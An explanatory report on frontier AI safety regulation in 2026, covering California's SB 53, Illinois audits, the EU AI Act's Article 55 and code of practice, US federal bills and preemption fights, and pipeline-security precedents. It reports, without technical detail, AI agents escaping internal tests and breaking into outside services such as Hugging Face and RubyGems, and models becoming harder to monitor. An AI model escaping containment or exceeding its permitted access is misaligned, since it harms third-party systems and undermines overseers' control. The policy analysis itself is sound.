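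OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were not always necessary at that risk level. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI did nothing wrong, but if it narrowed the requirement, OpenAI had arguably modified its framework, and SB 53 would have required it to publish the revised version with a justification. Because OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, a court might be reluctant to let it choose the more convenient meaning later. SB 53 excuses statements that a developer makes in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework.

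The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the release, but his office has been preparing to enforce the state's AI laws. Hirst and Hossain, lawyers at Jenner & Block, note that it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office will need such staff to interpret developers' records and determine whether a safeguard was in place on a given date.

### Do these laws require security or paperwork?

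A developer can comply with SB 53 and still have poor security, as long as it describes its protections honestly and keeps them in place. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for frameworks and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law does not require them to encrypt their weights, isolate their agents or fix a known flaw.

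SB 53, like the law against deception, may encourage companies to promise less. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a lawyer might well advise OpenAI to remove the requirement rather than clarify it.

Defenders of the laws can answer that publication makes other kinds of pressure possible. The Midas Project had a case only because OpenAI had published a framework with a specific requirement. Customers, insurers and journalists can compare one developer's text with another's, and a company that deletes a safeguard has to give a reason in public. A legislature can also write better standards once it has seen what the leading companies do. By contrast, when the Biden administration surveyed developers in 2024, outsiders learned nothing from the answers.

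Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Compliance documents are more useful when someone outside the company compares them with what employees do. For example, if a developer writes that its agents can't reach the internet during tests, an auditor can check the logs.

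Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for about a month. Events since then support the law's defenders more on openness than on security. The law gave critics a written text they could use to hold OpenAI accountable, but it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge or require a report when agents broke into Hugging Face.

The case for relying on disclosure is weakest for model weights. A developer may redact the details of how it protects them and has to report a theft only if someone gets hurt, so the public may not learn that the protection was poor or that it failed. From 2028, an Illinois auditor will at least be able to read the unredacted version. Legislatures could do more with a small amendment requiring developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, confidentially if necessary. Developers would still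 choose their own defenses, but the state would find out when those defenses failed.

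## The EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice

The three state laws leave developers to decide how well to protect their models, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires adequate cybersecurity from any company, including American ones, that puts one of the most advanced models on the EU market. The Act does not explain what "adequate" means. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice that does. A company that refuses to sign the code must still show that it meets the Act's requirement by other means.

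### What Article 55 requires

The security duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Article 55*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of such models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

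Providers have four duties, most of which activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces:

- They test the model, including by red-teaming.
- They assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from its "development, the placing on the market, or the use".
- They report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, "without undue delay".
- They "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

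Under Article 55, unlike SB 53, weak security is itself a violation, even if the developer has described it honestly.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and it sets no minimum revenue. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, but can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

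### How the code defines adequate security

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the code's three chapters limited to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter starts by writing a "Security Goal", in which it names the attackers its defenses must stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Foreign intelligence services are not listed by name, but a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect them.

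The company then adopts measures that meet the goal, including those in an appendix to the chapter. An example framework that METR (2025) based on the code includes encrypting the weights and limiting unmonitored internal access to them. A company may replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

These measures continue until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, whereas the 2023 White House commitments covered only unreleased weights. The code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are free to download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. As open models improve, the exemption covers more of the signatories' closed models.

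### What the AI Office and the public receive

By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a "Model Report". The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and describes its test results, its Security Goal and every security measure it uses. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. The company may redact the report only if national security law requires it to. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

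A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit its full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report, but this doesn't have to describe its security measures. The AI Office might therefore not learn how the company protects a model until three weeks after customers start using it. The AI Office also has no duty to approve the model before its release. By contrast, the American review gives officials early access to the model but, as far as is known, no description of how the developer protects the weights.

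The public receives much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their defenses. California's duty to publish a framework has no such necessity condition.

The code is stricter about theft than the state laws are. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has been injured. The deadline for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure is two days.

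### What signing changes

A provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, though some summaries describe it as a guarantee. For example, if a signatory adopted every listed measure but left a server open to the internet, the Commission could still find its protection inadequate.

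Under *Article 55*, a company that does not sign the code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". It could, for example, submit its own security plan and an outside audit for the Commission to assess. The company can then choose its own methods, but it has no agreed list of measures to point to if officials disagree with its choices.

### Who signed and who refused

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral among the code's signatories. Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

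Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, so if Meta had signed, its duty to guard them would have ended at release, but the Safety and Security chapter's duties on risk assessment and reporting would have remained.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

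### The Commission's powers and first requests

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026, and relied on companies' voluntary cooperation before then. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos.

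The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with California's cap of $1 million per violation.

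| Question | Article 55 | Safety and security chapter of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Companies that signed it, by their word |
| What must they do? | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Set and meet a Security Goal, send Model Reports, report incidents by fixed deadlines |
| Who can check? | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | The AI Office, from unredacted reports; outside evaluators and security reviewers |
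| What follows a breach? | Fines, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | No separate fine, but weaker evidence of compliance with Article 55 |
| How can it end? | EU legislators amend or repeal it | The company withdraws, or a formal standard replaces the code |

The Commission used these powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Most of the requests were probably not about security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates the requests to August 29, describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and missing summaries of training data. In the other, it asked some developers of the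 most advanced models how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release.

The Commission did not name the companies that received the security questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A request therefore does not imply that the Commission suspects a violation. But the Commission can fine a company that answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The White House never had such leverage over the companies that made commitments to it.

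### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The requests soon focused on the agents that had escaped from tests. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin, relaying that report, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office judged them insufficient (*'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

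On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their security and safety practices in response, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the answers arrived on November 24.

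The questions exposed a weakness in the duty to report. A short deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the intrusion. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

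OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act requires. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not enforce it until August.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine or restriction against either company.

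### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Any formal case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, because the agents escaped during internal tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", which makes it difficult to apply to unreleased models. Four members of the European Parliament also see a gap, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

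The Commission holds that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The text gives this reading some support. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development, and *Recital 114* calls for testing "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Those words would make little sense if every duty began on release day. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

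The Commission's case would be easier to make if an agent ran on a model already sold in Europe than if it ran on one that had never been released, because the exemption covers only work before a model reaches the market. A recall would also achieve little against a model that was never on the market.

### Too burdensome or too deferential?

No company has to sign the code, which answers Meta's complaint that it goes beyond the Act. But a company that refuses has to prove that its own methods are adequate without knowing what the Commission will accept. The code addresses Google's concern about trade secrets more directly, since the AI Office must keep the information it receives confidential. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports. When the code came out, Virkkunen said that AI stakeholders had helped design it and that it suited their needs, according to ASIS International.

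Critics on the other side could cite the same description as evidence that the companies had too much influence. Each signatory writes its own Security Goal and decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it may proceed with a model only if the risk meets those criteria. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

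The Commission can reply that signatories have to justify their choices in unredacted reports, and that it can now test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for these tests. The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on having enough staff to read the reports and run the tests. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has around 125 staff. Agence Europe earlier counted 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, while the code's lead drafters had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone.

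It also depends on access to the models. The EU had to wait months to test Mythos after the American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If the US barred a developer from giving foreigners access to a model while the EU demanded that access, the developer could not obey both.

In *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Borak (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for standards based on evolving industry practice, with government oversight. Industry practice can change faster than EU law, but in the summer of 2026 it also included test environments from which agents escaped.

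### Whether the Act changed security outside Europe

European law is most likely to change what an American company does worldwide in the area of weight security. A developer may keep copies of the same model in several countries, and a thief needs only one, so better protection for the European copies alone would do little to prevent theft. By contrast, a company can easily delay a release only in Europe or give a document only to European regulators.

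Even so, no US developer appears to have said publicly that it changed its security worldwide because of the Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might indicate future global norms, but this was a prediction. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on California's law, which suggests that a developer could write one document for both, but the example is for a hypothetical company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the code existed, so their frameworks alone are not evidence that the Act had an effect.

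OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the code before they disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. Signing the code did not prevent these failures, though the companies might have had more without it.

The AI Office may already have better evidence, because signatories have to record how and why they change their frameworks and send the updates to the office. An entry showing that a company encrypted its weights in all its data centers to meet its Security Goal would be strong evidence of a worldwide effect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's November answers may also describe new safeguards, but both companies had reason to tighten their containment after the summer's incidents, regardless of what the law required.

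## Proposals for a federal statute and the dispute over state law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, although members of both parties, OpenAI and several advocacy groups have proposed one. They disagree most about whether officials should be able to stop a model's release and whether a federal law should displace existing state laws. Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws by executive order, with limited results.

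### What only Congress can supply

An executive order can direct the NSA to test new models, but it can't compel developers to provide them. Congress can require developers to do so under its power over interstate commerce.

Congress can also set penalties, which Executive Order 14409 lacks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set penalties for developers of up to $1 million for each day a violation lasted. A statute can give developers a right of appeal, with a named court, deadlines, and a requirement that officials justify their decisions. It would also survive a change of president, unlike Biden's reporting order.

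Money also has to come from Congress. A president can move officials between projects but can't appropriate a larger budget for CAISI.

A statute wouldn't necessarily solve all of these problems. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes nine sections of the FRONTIER Act but mentions no funding. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, using only the staff the department could spare.

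### Four proposals

On May 11, 2026, three weeks before Trump signed the June order, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to screen new models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities before their release. According to CNA, the group wanted to bar companies that failed the screening from government contracts. The rules would apply to any company that spent at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. Losing federal contracts would matter to OpenAI or Google, but not to a developer that sells nothing to the government.

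OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants annual independent audits, mandatory protection for unreleased weights, and a federal law that displaces state laws on the same risks.

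In September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked for more than the June paper had proposed. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. The June paper had proposed reports only on incidents involving deployed models, which would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion because those agents were still in testing. Lehane wanted developers to notify any organization whose protected systems their models break into during development or evaluation. OpenAI says it will support state bills until Congress acts.

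Anthropic welcomed the voluntary June order as "an important step", according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. After the export control order later that month, the company accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent process. Anthropic concedes more on blocking than OpenAI's paper does.

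Senate negotiators have considered a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to a September Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and courts would probably have to decide what counts as reasonable.

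The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would have to publish a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements and pay for an annual audit. A developer with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a verification organization that Commerce licenses.

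These verifiers would have a harder job than the auditors in Illinois, who check whether a developer followed its own framework. Under the bill, a verifier would judge whether the protections are enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, since there is no agreed measure of either the benefits or the risk.

| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Senate draft |
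|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Government review before release | CAISI evaluation before release | Private verifiers assess the largest developers | No details reported |
| Power to block a release | No; failure costs a company its eligibility for contracts | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Audits | No details reported | Every year | Every year | No details reported |
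| Publication | No details reported | Frameworks, test findings and the developer's response | Frameworks, model reports and redacted audit reports | No details reported |
| State laws | No details reported | Displaced where they address the same risks | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overridden |

### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied in 2026

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would go as follows:

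1. The Secretary reaches a preliminary view and normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the risk is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days. It states its basis and what would end it.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
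4. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June gave neither reasons nor an end date. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received both, and at a hearing it could have seen the information behind the order. But it might not have got its models back any sooner, because the recall lasted 18 days and the Act would give the Secretary longer than that to decide after a hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a provisional order could run its full 45 days and lapse without a judge examining the evidence.

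The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited a fear of espionage instead might still try to restrict a model with an export control letter.

The bill's rules on reporting incidents are stricter than those in the state laws. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control over a model, which probably covers the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon, so the definition could cover attacks in which people direct a model, which California's definition leaves out.

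Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer match today's frontier models with half the computing power, the new model could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

### The executive order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, and an agency rule can displace state law if Congress gave the agency that power. The order is only an instruction to the president's own officials, so it cannot cancel state laws itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three indirect means the administration has used instead.

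The order created a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. To win, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. A state can normally keep enforcing its law until a judge agrees.

The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks. The condition applies only to "non-deployment" money, which pays for things other than building networks. A state could give up that money and keep its law, or argue in court that Congress never authorized the condition.

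Finally, the administration has turned to the Federal Trade Commission, which on July 1, 2026, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right about Colorado, its theory would be hard to extend to California's SB 53, because the commission enforces a ban on deception and SB 53 also forbids developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk.

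A year after the order, no court had ruled that it or the commission's theory displaces a state AI law. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. The lawsuits may have influenced legislators, but no ruling forced them to act. Illinois's governor signed that state's frontier law in July, almost seven months after Trump signed the order. The task force does not appear to have sued over that law or those in California and New York.

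Political pressure may have achieved as much as the order's legal tools. In February, the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill similar to SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

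### Preemption in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

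In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad bill that also covered AI education and the workforce. It would have written CAISI into law and preempted some state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said these might include all three frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the three-year preemption in court to get state measures struck down.

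The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft in July. Its preemption clause has no time limit but covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Trahan's office wrote in July that the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the bill doesn't define "new", so California could argue that its obligations are not new because they were in force before Congress acted. The clause also has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so SB 53 could lose its force up to a year before its federal replacement applied.

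On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would remain in force and federal law would override weaker ones. Deciding which law is stricter would be difficult. Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours but excludes thefts of model weights in which nobody is hurt. If a federal law allowed five days but covered every theft, each law would be stricter in one respect, and a developer might have to follow both.

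Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has called for a single national standard. At a December 1 panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The small-business argument also applies poorly to the frontier laws, which place their heaviest duties on large companies.

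Fiefia told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but that states should keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes and children's safety. He objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

No federal frontier safety law had passed by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill had three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on July 23. Neither committee appears to have voted on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revised version would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

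The Senate made less visible progress. In mid-September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

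Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

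Trump could still veto a bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. If every member voted, an override would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several areas but treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

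### The case for staying with voluntary review

The NSA can revise its benchmark whenever models change, but a number in a statute stays the same until Congress or an agency changes it. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, for example, could become outdated because Commerce could raise it but not lower it.

Supporters of voluntary review also worry that if an American developer had to wait three months for permission to release a model, its Chinese competitors could use that time to catch up.

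Their objections are strongest against a licensing power, under which no developer could release a model until officials approved it. Large companies can afford the lawyers and staff that an application requires. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's call for mandatory testing reflects business interests as well as safety concerns, because the testing would favor well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese open models out of the US market. Officials could also hurt a developer they disliked by not answering its application.

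### The case for a statute

A voluntary review covers only the developers that agree to it, and the least careful developers have the most reason to decline. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

The government can block models even if the review stays voluntary, as the Commerce Department did in June under export control law. A statute could confirm or limit that power.

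A statute does not have to create a licensing system. The effects of these proposals differ greatly when officials are slow. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month and developers submit four. Under a licensing law, the backlog would grow by two models a month. Under OpenAI's plan, developers could release the untested models once the deadline passed. The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models unless the Commerce Department intervened.

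The best argument for a license is that an emergency order can't retrieve copies of an open model once a developer publishes its weights, so officials have to act before the release. A license limited to the most dangerous open models would address this, but it would also burden the developers who offer the main alternative to the largest companies.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers of dangerous models will voluntarily submit them for review. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has promised early access to its models. If the other leading developers do the same, a legal requirement would add little. The case for a statute would be much stronger if even one developer with a model as capable as Mythos refused.

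The two sides also make different assumptions about delay. The voluntary review can already take up to 30 days, so a mandatory review of the same length would delay only the developers that would have skipped the voluntary one. The argument about China therefore requires evidence that a mandatory review would take much longer, or that Chinese developers could catch up in a month.

Whether regulation would entrench large companies depends on its thresholds. A startup that had spent $200 million on AI would not need a framework or an audit under the FRONTIER Act, though it would have to publish model reports if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A licensing law without a spending threshold would burden the startup much more.

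Supporters of mandatory testing assume that government testers find dangers that developers miss. The NSA and CAISI have examined models and may already know whether this is true. They could publish the number of serious problems they found that developers had missed, without describing the problems.

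## What voluntary and binding security rules achieved in other industries

No rule for frontier AI has been in force long enough to show whether it prevents thefts or intrusions, but some older industries have longer records. American pipeline operators had voluntary cybersecurity guidelines until a serious attack in 2021, after which the government issued binding directives. Chemical companies ran a voluntary environmental program whose results two researchers could measure. The most dangerous chemical plants had binding security standards until 2023, when the law authorizing them expired.

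### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. For almost two decades it relied on operators' voluntary cooperation. Beginning in 2003, its staff visited operators that agreed to a review and went through 150 questions about their security planning, according to a TSA (2026) filing with the White House budget office. The agency also published voluntary security guidelines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found weaknesses in this oversight in 2018 and 2019 and made 15 recommendations, according to Industrial Cyber's *US GAO reports that TSA failed to address two pipeline cybersecurity related*.

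In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The attack shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for days. Colonial carried roughly 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*.

TSA issued its first binding directive that same month. It could move this fast because Congress had already given it the power. A statute quoted in TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* lets its head issue a directive without public notice or comment when transportation security requires it immediately. Ordinary rulemaking is much slower. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in 16 sectors to report cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* found the final rule still under review in October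 2026.

The May directive told operators to compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines and report any gaps. This was a weak requirement because the guidelines left out key protective measures (GAO, 2021). A second directive, in July, required specific protections, a plan for responding to attacks, and a yearly review of how each operator's computer systems were designed.

TSA marked the July directive as sensitive security information, a legal category that restricts who may see a document, and gave it to the operators it covered. The public had only an outline from DHS's official notice, *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), which mentioned "specified mitigation measures" and the government guidance they drew on.

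Many operators found the requirements unworkable. One rule made them reset the passwords on all their industrial systems within a fairly short time, which SecurityWeek explains is far harder than on office computers. A controller that runs a pump, for example, may be miles away and unable to stop while a technician works on it. So many operators asked for workarounds or more time that the requests overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team.

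The agency loosened some requirements in December 2021 and rewrote the directive in July 2022, this time publishing the text. TSA (2022) called the new version "performance-based" instead of prescriptive. It sets results that operators must achieve, such as keeping an intruder in the office network from reaching the pumps, and lets them choose how. Each operator writes a plan, TSA approves it, and inspectors check whether the operator follows it. Since 2023, operators have also had to test whether their plans work.

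The operators had read the secret version, and their complaints led to the rewrite, so the improvement should not be credited to publication. Secrecy mainly kept out criticism from independent engineers, who might have spotted the password problem sooner. The rewrite probably also made publication safer, since an attacker learns less from a required result than from a list of required defenses. The operators' own plans are still confidential.

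Compliance has been mixed. All the covered operators now have approved plans, according to TSA's filing, though many had to revise and resubmit them because they were confused about what the agency wanted. Keeping the paperwork current takes each operator about 800 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. But the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that TSA had not ensured that all operators met the 2021 requirements on time (DHS OIG (2023)), and HSToday reports that TSA had no formal system for tracking their progress. According to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*, GAO found in January 2024 that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them.

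These findings concern plans and oversight, and nobody appears to have shown that attacks on pipelines have become rarer or less damaging since 2021. The case shows only that binding directives got every covered operator to write a security plan that the government accepted, which 18 years of voluntary reviews had not required.

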